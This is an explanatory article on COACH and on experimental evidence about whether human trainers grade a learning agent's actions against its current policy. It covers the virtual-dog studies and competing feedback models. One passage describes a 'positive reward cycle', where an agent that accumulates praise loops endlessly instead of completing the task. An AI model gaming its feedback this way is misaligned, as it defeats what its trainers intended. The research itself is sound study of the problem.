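# COACH and the evidence that human trainers' feedback works like an advantage signal

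## What does it mean for a trainer's feedback to depend on the learner's policy?

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person helps an artificial agent learn a behaviour, sometimes just by pressing one button for approval and another for disapproval. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm that learns from such feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They also claimed that trainers judge an action against the way the learner has been behaving, and that an algorithm that learns from trainers should allow for this.

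Suppose a dog that has always run through the flower bed to reach the house goes round the far side of the lawn one morning instead. This spares the flowers but takes much longer than the paved path, and its owner may well praise it. Now suppose the neighbours' dog, which has kept to the paved path for months, takes the same route round the lawn. Its owner has some reason to scold it, or at least to withhold a treat. Both dogs did the same thing in the same garden, and both owners ultimately want the same behaviour. If the owners respond differently because the dogs have different habits, their feedback is policy-dependent.

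### The training setting

At each step, the agent acts in its current situation while a person watches live and occasionally sends a positive or negative signal. Knox and Stone (2009) set the problem up this way in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They deliberately left out the numeric reward that a reinforcement learner normally collects from its environment, such as the points in a game, so that the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. The signal can come from a push-button or a spoken "yes" or "no", as long as a computer can turn it into a number. This suits people who can judge a behaviour but could not perform it themselves, and Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter.

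MacGlashan and colleagues work in the same setting. The trainer wants to teach a particular behaviour, called the target policy, and the agent must learn it from the feedback alone.

### Policy, value and advantage

A *state* is the learner's situation at a given moment, such as where in the garden the dog is standing. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability for each action in each state. For example, if a dog nearly always cuts through the flowers, its policy might give that action a probability of 0.9 when the dog is at the garden gate.

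Comparing actions also requires deciding how much future rewards count. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets this. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps after the next reward counts as 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

The *value* of a state, V, is the total discounted reward that a learner can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. The *action value*, Q, is the same total for a learner that first takes one particular action and only then goes back to its policy. The *advantage*, A, is the difference between the two, and measures how much better the action is than what the learner does on average in that state. In symbols:

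$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, T is the probability that the action leads to a next state s′, and R is the reward for that transition. The superscript π on V, Q and A shows that each is defined for a particular policy and can change when that policy does.

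The dog at the gate can take the flower bed or the detour, and we assume it finishes whichever route it starts. Reaching the door is worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The detour gets there on the sixth step, so its action value is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 6. The flower bed gets there on the second step, which is worth 9, but trampling the flowers brings an immediate penalty of 7, so its action value is 2. If the dog takes the flower bed nine times in ten, its value at the gate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, and the flower bed has an advantage of −0.4. If the dog instead takes the detour nine times in ten, its value at the gate rises to 5.6, so the detour's advantage is 0.4 and the flower bed's is −3.6. The action values are the same in both cases, but the detour's advantage falls from 3.6 to 0.4 because the dog's policy has changed.

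With only two actions, the better one can never have a negative advantage, so praise for it can shrink but has no reason to turn into scolding. For praise to become scolding, there must be a third route. Suppose the paved path is also open, which reaches the door on the third step and is worth about 8. If a dog takes the path nine times in ten and the detour otherwise, the value at the gate is 7.8, and the detour now has an advantage of −1.8. The neighbours' dog is in this position.

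The formulas include a reward function R, but in live training nobody has written one down, and the signals come from a person. Saying that feedback resembles the advantage therefore assumes that the trainer has some standard for the task, such as getting to the door quickly while avoiding the flowers, that serves as R. It also assumes that the trainer's signals follow the pattern the formula gives under that standard, though the trainer need not calculate anything.

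### Feedback that tracks the learner, and feedback that does not

Policy-dependent feedback on an action depends on the state, the action, the behaviour the trainer wants and the learner's current policy. Policy-independent feedback depends only on the first three. For example, a trainer might give +1 for every step that matches the target policy and −1 for every other step. A trainer with a finer scale might always give the detour a mild +0.3, however the dog has behaved before.

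Feedback can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as when trainers get tired or change their minds about what to teach. Praise that declines over an afternoon is therefore weak evidence of policy dependence. A better test holds the state and action fixed and varies only what the trainer has seen the learner do before. MacGlashan and colleagues ran such a test with a virtual dog.

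A trainer cannot see the learner's action probabilities and has to estimate them from what the learner does. People seem to manage this in simple cases. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train a virtual dog to keep to the path in a small garden over eight game days. The dog's moves followed a script, in which the chance of a random step fell from certainty on the first two days to zero by the sixth. After each day, participants judged how good the dog was at the task and how much it had improved since the day before. Their judgments followed the script closely, with average correlations of 0.93 for skill and 0.85 for improvement. But this was a tiny grid with one steadily improving dog, so it is weak evidence of how well a person can estimate the policy of a robot that makes many decisions a second. MacGlashan and colleagues leave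 open how a trainer's picture of the policy differs from the real one.

### How earlier methods interpreted the signal

The most direct approach gives the person's signals to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as reward to accumulate over time. Cobot, a software agent in the online world LambdaMOO, learned from its users' feedback in this way in 2001. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal later built a similar agent in a virtual kitchen, which added the person's signals to the reward from its environment. The approach can work, but a learner that accumulates praise may find ways to collect it that the trainer never intended. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs. The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that runs up the path and comes back through the garden. For 36 of the 39, the loop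 earned more praise than punishment, so a dog that maximised its total could keep repeating the loop and never go into the house. This problem, called a positive reward cycle, is the main reason later researchers took praise to be a comment on an action, roughly "that was right". Ho, Cushman and colleagues took up this reading again in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

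Knox and Stone built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for the live setting. The agent fits a model that predicts what signal the trainer will give for each state and action. When a signal arrives, the agent shifts the model's prediction towards it. When no signal arrives, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. It then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, since an attentive trainer has presumably already taken an action's long-term effects into account. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, point out that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, later extended the method to high-dimensional states.

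TAMER's model takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the learner's policy. Knox and Stone guessed that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which makes the feedback "a moving target", and they called for a learning procedure that could follow such changes. They had not tested this guess, and a procedure that follows changes after they happen need not model why they happen.

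A further family of methods treats each signal as evidence about which action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, called their 2013 algorithm Advise. It assumes that a "right" or "wrong" from the trainer is correct with some probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, then, taken by itself, the action is optimal with probability

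$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C at 0.8, two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give a probability of 0.94. Griffith and colleagues combined this with ordinary learning from the environment's reward. They tested it with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Other authors often call the algorithm Policy Shaping, after the paper. MacGlashan and colleagues note that it is unrelated to the animal trainers' strategy of the same name, in which a trainer rewards a poor action while it is still an improvement and punishes it later.

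SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) also treats a trainer's silence as evidence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues grouped the participants in their user studies by when they gave feedback. Of 227 people, 125 usually praised correct actions and did not respond to wrong ones, while 93 usually responded to both. Silence from a trainer in the first group suggests that the action was wrong. If the trainer always praises what looks correct, never punishes, and misjudges one action in ten, silence is nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. SABL uses such probabilities to infer which target policy best explains the full record of signals and silences.

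Advise and SABL both assume that, apart from error, the trainer's response depends only on the action and the target policy. The detour example shows the problem with this assumption. Suppose that an owner says "right" to the detour five times while the dog is giving up the flower bed, and "wrong" five times once it has learned the paved path. Each signal made sense when the owner gave it, but in Advise the labels cancel, so Δ is 0 and the formula returns a probability of one half, the same as with no feedback.

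Unlike all of these, COACH treats the signal as an estimate of the advantage under the learner's current policy and uses it to adjust that policy directly. On this reading, the early praise and the later scolding are both informative and do not contradict each other.

### Two algorithms called COACH

A different algorithm is also called COACH, short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. It is the work of Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar, and *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) dates it to 2015. The trainer says whether an action should be a bit more or a bit less, rather than whether it was good. The method is for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, and the trainer gives a signal of −1, 0 or 1 for each dimension of the action. The algorithm multiplies that signal by a fixed step size and shifts the policy by the result.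 Poole and Lee distinguish evaluative feedback, which judges what the agent did, from corrective feedback, which also carries information about what it should have done.

The deep-learning versions are just as easy to mix up. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) extended the corrective algorithm to neural networks and trained a small real robot to drive round a track from camera images. They called their version Deep COACH, or D-COACH. A neural-network version of the evaluative algorithm followed a year later, and it is also called Deep COACH.

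## Do people grade the same action differently after seeing the learner behave differently?

MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog whose every move the researchers had scripted. All participants eventually graded the same walk, but beforehand some had seen the dog do worse, some the same and some better.

### The dog and its three routes

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and asked each one to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without going through any green squares. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (2020), the doctoral thesis of Guan Wang, a co-author of the 2017 paper, describes the layout. The grid has two rows of five squares. The dog starts in the bottom row, on the second square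 from the left. The two squares to its right are green, to stand for grass, and the yellow goal is just beyond them in the bottom right corner.

The researchers described dogs as "bad", "alright" or "good" according to the route they took:

- A bad dog walks straight through the grass and reaches the goal in three steps.
- A good dog goes up to the top row, along it and down to the goal, which takes five steps.
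- An alright dog first steps left into the corner, then goes up and along the top row. It avoids the grass but needs seven steps.

After every step, the participant gave feedback by moving a slider that always started in the middle. Labels along the slider marked levels of reward, such as praise and treats, and of punishment, such as scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers converted the responses to numbers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

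Before training began, the researchers told participants that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task because of earlier training, and showed them examples. Each participant then watched three episodes, each a complete walk from the start to the goal. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. According to Wang, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the *improving* condition a bad dog became alright, in the *steady* condition an alright dog stayed alright, and in the *degrading* condition a good dog became alright.

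The comparison uses only the first step of the third walk, when the dog moves left into the corner. By then, every participant had seen the dog leave that square twice, so they could compare the new step with an earlier one. Later steps don't allow as clean a comparison. For example, a bad dog had never been in the top row, so its trainer had no earlier behaviour there to compare with.

If feedback is policy-independent, the three groups should give the step left about the same grade. If it is policy-dependent, the group whose dog improved should grade the step higher, because their dog has just stopped walking into the grass. For the other two groups, the step left is either what the dog usually does or worse than that.

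### What the participants gave

| Condition | Dog in the first two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | one-sided, Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 |
| Steady | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | two-sided, Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 |
| Degrading | good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | one-sided, Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 |

People who had watched the dog walk through the grass (the improving group) tended to praise the step left, while the other two groups tended to punish it. On a 100-point scale, the improving group's mean was 28 points above the steady group's and 21 points above the degrading group's. These gaps are substantial, about as large as the spread of responses within each group or larger.

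MacGlashan and colleagues first compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the responses together and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. The groups differed at p < 0.01, meaning that a result this strong would turn up less than one time in a hundred if the groups did not really differ. The researchers then compared the groups two at a time with the Mann–Whitney test, using a stricter threshold (the Bonferroni correction) to allow for the multiple comparisons. The improving group differed from each of the other groups at p < 0.01, but the steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably from each other.

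These comparisons are the main evidence that feedback is policy-dependent. The groups had the same instructions and saw the same step in the same place, but they graded it differently. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation because it might make people respond less, but it gives them no reason to switch from praise to punishment.

The tests in the table check only whether each group's feedback was really positive or really negative. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks one group's responses by size, ignoring the sign, and then compares the total ranks of the positive and negative responses. This matters because MacGlashan and colleagues claim that the learner's policy influences whether people give positive or negative feedback, not just how much they give.

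The evidence for punishment in the steady and degrading groups is fairly solid, but the evidence for praise in the improving group is weaker. Its Z of 1.71 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 on a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, and about 0.09 on a two-sided test, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The degrading result would be significant on either test. The one-sided test was legitimate because the researchers had planned it and had a clear prediction, but a few different responses could have changed whether the improving result was significant.

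The improving group was also divided. Half of its responses were at or above 24, about halfway up the positive side of the slider, but the mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or lower. Seeing improvement made praise more likely, but a good number of people still punished the dog when it avoided the grass, presumably because it was walking away from the goal.

The steady dog received slightly harsher feedback than the degrading one, although the difference could easily be chance. If trainers measured each action against the dog's earlier behaviour, one might expect the degrading dog to receive the harshest feedback. In their January 2017 preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues predicted only that the improving dog would receive more positive feedback than the other two. The results support that prediction, but they don't show that people distinguish between a dog that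 has stayed the same and one that has got worse, which is a problem for any precise numerical model of the feedback.

None of the three accounts of the experiment (the paper, the preprint and Wang's thesis) gives the number of participants, but it can be roughly estimated from the published figures. In a simple test of a mean, Z is about equal to the mean divided by the standard deviation, times the square root of the number of people. Solving for the number of people gives about 15 in the improving group, 18 in the steady group and 20 in the degrading group. These estimates could be well off because the Wilcoxon test uses ranks rather than means, but they suggest that the study had dozens of participants rather than hundreds.

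### Weak points in the design

The experiment isolates one step very well, so the whole result depends on one action in one square of a ten-square grid. That action, a step left, is unusual because it avoids the grass but leads away from the goal, so it is easy to see as either good or bad, depending on what it is compared with. The dog's history might matter less for an action that is plainly right or plainly wrong, but the experiment doesn't test this.

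Someone who has just heard that their dog is "bad" may also take the label as a cue to be lenient, whatever the dog then does. The labels, the examples and the first two walks all pointed the same way, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Trainers in ordinary live training have no such label, and they may judge the learner less accurately and more slowly than these participants did.

It is also not entirely clear what the examples showed. The 2017 paper says participants saw examples of each behaviour, which could mean all three routes, but according to Wang, they watched the behaviour their own dog had learned. The difference matters most for the steady group. Someone who had seen the good route would know the dog could do better and have a clear reason to punish the step left, while someone who had seen only the alright route would have to notice the shorter way on their own.

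Another problem is that the dog never learned from the feedback. A participant in the steady condition might scold the dog for stepping left in the first walk, then see it do the same in the second and third. By then a harsh grade may partly express annoyance that the dog ignored the scolding. Wang similarly suggests that trainers may grow disappointed when a learner stays at the same level for a long time, and may start to punish behaviour they used to accept. In the improving condition, a participant who scolded the dog for walking on the grass would have seen it apparently take the correction, so some of the praise may have been for listening. In both cases the feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but the trainer is not simply comparing the action with the learner's usual one.

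Letting the dog learn would have removed this problem, but different participants would have taught their dogs different things, and the final walks would no longer have matched. The dog had to be scripted for everyone to grade exactly the same step.

Finally, the design can't show whose behaviour the participants used for comparison. After watching two walks through the grass, people might have given almost any other route the same praise, even if a different dog had taken it. This would be an ordinary contrast effect, in which a judgment shifts because of what came just before it. The distinction matters because COACH assumes that trainers compare an action with the policy of the learner in front of them. A group that watched one dog for two walks and then graded another could have separated the two explanations, but the study had no such group.

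### Later experiments

No published study seems to have repeated the three-condition dog experiment. Later overviews still treat policy-dependent feedback as established, but cite little evidence for it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes policy-independent and policy-dependent models of feedback, and cites only the 2017 paper for the second. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that people adapt their feedback to the policy they observe during training, and cites one source.

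Some later experiments bear on this question, although they were designed for other purposes. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs that really did learn. Each dog moved along a row of four tiles with the door to its home at the right-hand end. It started on the tile next to the door, and the participant had to teach it to go home from every tile. A dog that went straight home would never visit the other tiles, so the participant first had to coax it left, by rewarding steps away from the door or punishing steps towards it, and then teach it to go right.

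Participants had up to 40 steps to train each dog. At each step, they gave feedback from −1 to 1 on a slider or pressed a button to do nothing. A display described as a brain scanner showed them the dog's current preferences and what it planned to do on each tile, so they could see the learner's policy directly.

To check whether people changed their feedback as the dog learned, Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each participant had given for the same action on the same tile. They then used the shuffled feedback to train 1,000 simulated dogs per participant, and none learned the task. The order of the feedback therefore mattered, since a reward for stepping left was useful early in the lesson but harmful later.

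The success rates for the different kinds of dog are consistent with this. One kind was a Q-learner, which keeps a score for every action. It ignored future rewards and gave the latest feedback 90 per cent of the weight when it updated a score. People successfully trained about half of these dogs (51 or 47 per cent, depending on whether they could preview the effect of their feedback). Another kind also ignored future rewards but gave equal weight to all past feedback for an action, and people successfully trained only about 26 per cent of those. If a trainer first rewards a step and later punishes it, a learner that relies mostly on the latest feedback will adapt faster than one that averages all of it. This probably explains part of the gap, although Chuang and colleagues attribute the Q-learner's success more generally to its being predictable and easy to control from one step to the next.

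The study is good evidence that people can change their feedback on an action to suit the learner, but weaker evidence that they do so naturally, because nobody could solve this task otherwise. The kind of change also differs from the one in the 2017 experiment. A teacher who punishes a dog for going home is trying to get it to explore places where it still has something to learn. The teacher is not judging the step to be worse than usual, since the dog should eventually go home. The shuffling test is also limited because even the best kind of dog failed to learn about half the time. Where a participant's original feedback had failed, it is no surprise that the shuffled version failed too.

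*Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) is the closest later test of the original question. Ho and colleagues had found that people use reward and punishment to communicate, and Sarin and Cushman wanted to know how teachers decide what to communicate. In their study, 243 people taught a learner whose behavior was again scripted. The learner had to find one target among 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. The target was worth 100 points and every other object was worth 1. The teacher knew the target and could only grade each choice, from "very bad" to "very good".

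All the learners made the same first three choices. The first object had nothing in common with the target, the second had the right shape, and the third had the right shape and colour. On the fourth choice the learners split into three types, each picking an object with exactly two correct features. The "base" learner kept the right shape and added the right pattern. The "incidental" learner kept the right colour and added the right pattern. The "novel" learner gave up both shape and colour for the right pattern and tone.

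Teachers graded the three learners' fourth choices differently, even though the choices were equally close to the target and equally valuable. Grading by closeness or value alone would have given all three learners the same score. On a scale from −2 to 2, the base learner received −0.27 on average, the incidental learner −0.93 and the novel learner −1.32. The differences between base and incidental (p < 0.001) and between incidental and novel (p = 0.009) were statistically reliable.

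This supports the idea that people grade an action in light of what the learner did before. The novel learner also received the worst grade despite discovering the most new information, which the dog experiment could not have shown. Sarin and Cushman interpret this as a preference for building on common ground, in which teachers want the learner to keep what it has already got right and punish it for dropping that, even when it gains as much elsewhere. If this is correct, trainers compare an action with the learner's past in more than one way. They may ask both whether it is better than before and whether it shows that the learner understood the earlier feedback.

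Sarin and Cushman's result has a simpler explanation, though. They used one history and three different choices, whereas the dog experiment held the action fixed and varied the history. The base learner always had the right shape, the incidental learner always had the right colour and the novel learner had neither. A teacher who thinks shape matters more than colour, and colour more than tone, would produce the same order of grades without considering the past. Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that shape and colour may be easier to notice and communicate about, and recommend repeating the experiment with other features. Until someone does, their result is suggestive but doesn't confirm the 2017 finding.

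The appendix to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on learning from real-time human feedback, compares the recorded feedback of 50 evaluators with the agent's behaviour in the games Bowling, Find Treasure and a one-on-one version of Hide and Seek. Stretches of play that looked nearly identical received very different feedback at different moments, which the paper takes as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Some of the variation could be policy dependence, if the evaluators' opinion of the agent had changed in between. Slow reactions and wandering attention would also produce it. The recordings can't separate these explanations because the agent's earlier behaviour wasn't controlled, as it was in the experiment with scripted dogs.

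## How well does the advantage function describe what people give?

The scripted-dog experiment shows that a learner's history can change the grade an action receives. A learning algorithm needs an exact rule for how much that history matters. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers grade an action by its advantage, which is its action value minus the value of what the learner usually does. They argue that this rule reproduces three habits that animal trainers deliberately learn. Their own data are a harder test, and the rule fits them only in part.

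### Three habits of animal trainers

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, behaviour analysts, who study how reward and punishment change behaviour, teach trainers to adjust their feedback to the learner in these ways:

- *Diminishing returns*: the trainer gradually gives less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it.
- *Differential feedback*: the size of the feedback follows the size of the improvement or deterioration.
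- *Policy shaping*: the trainer praises a suboptimal action while it is an improvement, and punishes it after the learner has moved past it.

In their preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues explain why an agent should be able to learn from a trainer with these habits. With diminishing returns, feedback fades as the learner improves, which saves the trainer effort and means nobody has to declare the training over. Differential feedback shows the learner which behaviours matter most. Policy shaping gives the learner a direction to move in at every stage, even if finding the target behaviour by trial and error would take far too long.

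To see how the advantage produces all of this, suppose a learner has three actions in some state, with values of 0, 6 and 10, and the trainer wants the action worth 10. The learner at first nearly always chooses the worst action, then settles on the middle one, and finally adopts the best.

| Stage | Probability of each action (worth 0, 6, 10) | Value of the state | Advantage of the action worth 0 | Advantage of the action worth 6 | Advantage of the action worth 10 |
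|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| Middle | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 6.4 | −6.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Late | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.6 | −9.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

The early row shows differential feedback, since the best action earns more praise than the middle one, in proportion to how much each improves on the learner's usual behaviour. The last column shows diminishing returns, with praise for the best action falling from 9.4 to 0.4 as the learner chooses it more often. The middle action shows policy shaping, because its feedback goes from strong praise to a mild reprimand and then to a clear one even though its value to the learner stays at 6.

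A rearrangement of the definition shows why this happens. The value of the state is an average over all the actions, so we can split it into the part due to action *a* and the part due to everything else:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \big(1-\pi(s,a)\big)\,\big[\,Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}_{\text{other}}(s)\,\big]$$

Here Q̄ is the average action value of the other actions, weighted by how often the learner chooses each of them. The term in brackets sets the sign of the feedback, which is positive when the action is better than what the learner would otherwise have done. The factor in front shrinks the feedback as the learner chooses the action more often. For the middle action, the feedback is 0.9 × (6 − 0) = 5.4 at the early stage and 0.1 × (6 − 10) = −0.4 at the middle stage.

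The example holds the action values fixed while the policy changes, because MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the learner already behaves optimally in every other state. In ordinary training, a learner improves in many states at once, which changes the action values too. For example, a detour becomes more valuable to a dog as it learns how to finish it.

The three habits are good evidence that an algorithm should allow for policy-dependent feedback, but weaker evidence for the advantage in particular. They describe what experts advise, and most people who train a learning agent have never had that advice. Other rules would produce much the same habits. For example, a trainer who compared each action with the learner's previous action in the same situation would praise an improvement, give no feedback when the learner repeated it, and punish a return to the worse action.

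The advantage function makes the unusual prediction that a trainer who graded by it would give as much punishment as praise in the long run, however good the learner was. The value of a state is the learner's own average return from it, so the advantages of the actions it takes must average zero. At the early stage in the table, nine actions in ten earn −0.6 and one in ten earns +5.4, which cancel out. Once the learner always acted correctly, the trainer would give no feedback.

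### The dog that never changed

To apply the rule to the dog experiment, we assume that the dog loses 1 point for each step and another 5 for each square of grass, with no discounting. It then loses 13 points on the route through the grass, 5 on the good route, and 7 on the alright route, which begins with the step left. The researchers measured feedback on a different scale, so only the signs and the order of the last two columns are comparable.

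| Condition | Value of the dog's usual route | Advantage of the step left | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | −13 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Steady | −7 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Degrading | −5 | −2 | −10.8 |

The advantage function predicts the right sign of feedback for the improving and degrading dogs. It predicts no feedback for the steady dog, which had always stepped left, but people punished that dog. The prediction of no feedback does not depend on the invented costs. If a learner always takes the same action in a state, its average value there equals the value of that action, so the advantage is zero whatever the trainer cares about.

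The gap between the advantage function's prediction and people's feedback is considerable. On the similar slider that Ho and colleagues used, scolding is halfway between doing nothing and an electric shock. If the labels here were spaced the same way, scolding would be at −25, close to the steady group's median response of −23.5.

In defence of the advantage account, participants had seen only two walks and may not have believed that the dog always went left. Suppose a participant thought the dog would go left 60 per cent of the time and otherwise take the good route. By the rearranged formula, the step left would have an advantage of 0.4 × (−7 + 5) = −0.8, which has the right sign but is less than half the size of the −2 for the degrading dog. If the participant thought the dog might also go back to the grass, the advantage could be positive. Uncertainty about the policy can explain some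 punishment, but it doesn't explain why people were no milder with the steady dog than with the degrading one.

The improving dog fits the advantage function less neatly than the table suggests. The +6 assumes that, after stepping left, the dog will go round the grass. Strictly speaking, an action value assumes that the learner returns to its old policy afterwards, and nobody had seen this dog in the corner before. If it turned round and walked through the grass as usual, it would lose 15 points over the whole trip, and the step left would have an advantage of −2. Participants graded the step before they saw the next one, so they had reason to praise it if they recognised the start of the alright route, or to scold it if they saw a dog wandering away from the goal. This may partly explain why the improving group was so divided.

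The data therefore support only the claim that people tend to praise an action when it improves on what the learner did before. They don't show that people's feedback measures the size of the advantage, or even that the feedback is zero where the advantage is zero. Shah, Halpern and colleagues, including MacGlashan's co-author Michael Littman, are more cautious in a later paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). They still say that the advantage models feedback well, but they treat it as one of three schemes a trainer might use and assume that nobody knows in advance which one a trainer will choose.

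### A baseline between habit and target

One way to repair the rule is to change what the trainer compares the action with. The following is a conjecture, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not propose it. Perhaps trainers judge an action against something between the learner's current behaviour and the behaviour they want:

$$f = Q(s,a) - \big[(1-w)\,V^{\pi}(s) + w\,V^{*}(s)\big]$$

Here f is the feedback, V* is the value of the state under the target policy, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. When w is 0, f is the advantage, and when w is 1, the trainer judges each action against a baseline that depends on the target policy instead of the learner's.

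With w at 0.5 and the same invented costs, the improving dog gets +2, the steady dog −1 and the degrading dog −2. All three signs now match the data, as they do for any w strictly between 0 and 0.75. The steady dog gets a reprimand because its habit falls short of what the trainer wants, although the dog has not got worse.

Three averages can't confirm a formula with an adjustable weight, especially when we made up the costs. The formula also still gives the degrading dog the harshest feedback, whereas participants leaned the other way, though that difference could be chance. A clearer test would use several steady dogs with habits at different distances from the target. Punishment should grow with distance under the mixed baseline but stay at zero under the pure advantage. Whether a shifted baseline would harm a learner such as COACH depends on how the algorithm uses the signal.

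### Feedback as quality or correctness

A simpler possibility is that trainers grade an action by how good it is in the long run, regardless of who takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that TAMER's use of feedback fits this view, since TAMER chooses correctly if the feedback ranks actions in the same order as their optimal values.

Under this account, the trainers' job is much easier, because they need to understand the task but don't need to keep track of the learner. It also explains why the steady and degrading groups' grades did not reliably differ, since the step left was equally poor in both cases. Some of Ho and colleagues' results also fit. In one of their experiments, people gave slightly more praise for correct steps nearer the house, about 0.06 more per step on a scale from −1 to 1, as expected if they valued each step by how soon it would lead to the goal. The trend was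 not reliable in a longer version of the experiment.

*Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes four models of how people might use evaluative feedback they receive. Two of the models treat the feedback as information about an action's long-run value. All four describe the learner, so they provide little evidence about what the teacher has in mind.

The account does not explain the grade people gave the improving dog. The dog's step left was no better than the same step in the other two conditions, but people graded it much higher.

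A second policy-independent account treats feedback as a label for whether the action matches the target policy. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes the Advise algorithm this way. The dog experiment supports the label account more than its headline result suggests. The target route starts with a step up, so the step left is wrong, and most people in the steady and degrading groups punished it. Many people in the improving group did too.

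The way people use a slider is also consistent with their feedback being labels. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 39 people graded single steps, 79 per cent of the responses were very close to one of the five marked points on the scale. People may well be choosing between about five grades (a shock, a scolding, nothing, praise or a treat), which would make it hard to distinguish an advantage of 3.6 from one of 5.4.

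The label account doesn't easily explain why half of the improving group gave clear praise. One explanation is that participants used different rules, with some labelling the action and others comparing it with the dog's past behaviour. Group averages can't show whether this happened, but other experiments have found that trainers differ. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built algorithms on the premise that the meaning of feedback depends partly on the trainer's strategy, and Ho and colleagues found two different ways of grading the same steps.

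### Feedback as communication

Ho and colleagues contrast two kinds of learner that a trainer might have in mind. One treats feedback as reward and tries to collect as much of it as possible. The other treats feedback as a message about which behaviour the trainer wants. This second learner starts with some idea of how likely each target policy is and updates it after every signal:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

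Here h is the history of states, actions and feedback so far, and each factor is the probability that the trainer would have given that signal if π* were the target. Praising an action makes policies that include it more likely, and punishing it makes them less likely. The learner then chooses the action most likely to be correct. Ho and colleagues call this *action signalling*.

They tested what kind of learner people implicitly assume they are teaching. The task used a three-by-three grid with a path along the left and top edges and a garden in the other four squares. The learner had to follow the path four steps from the bottom left corner to the house in the top right.

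In the first experiment, on single steps, the researchers grouped the 39 participants by how similar their responses were. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as action signalling predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and the other 8 fell into smaller clusters. Ho and colleagues call the second pattern *state training* and suggest that these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain this pattern, since only 5 of the 16 left out the house when asked to describe the goal.

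The slider in the original experiment ran from shocks to treats and mixed physical feedback with spoken feedback, so participants might have treated its two halves differently. To check this, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used a scale with only physical labels (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and the other half used one with only spoken labels, from harsh scolding to strong praise. The two groups' average responses differed by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be chance.

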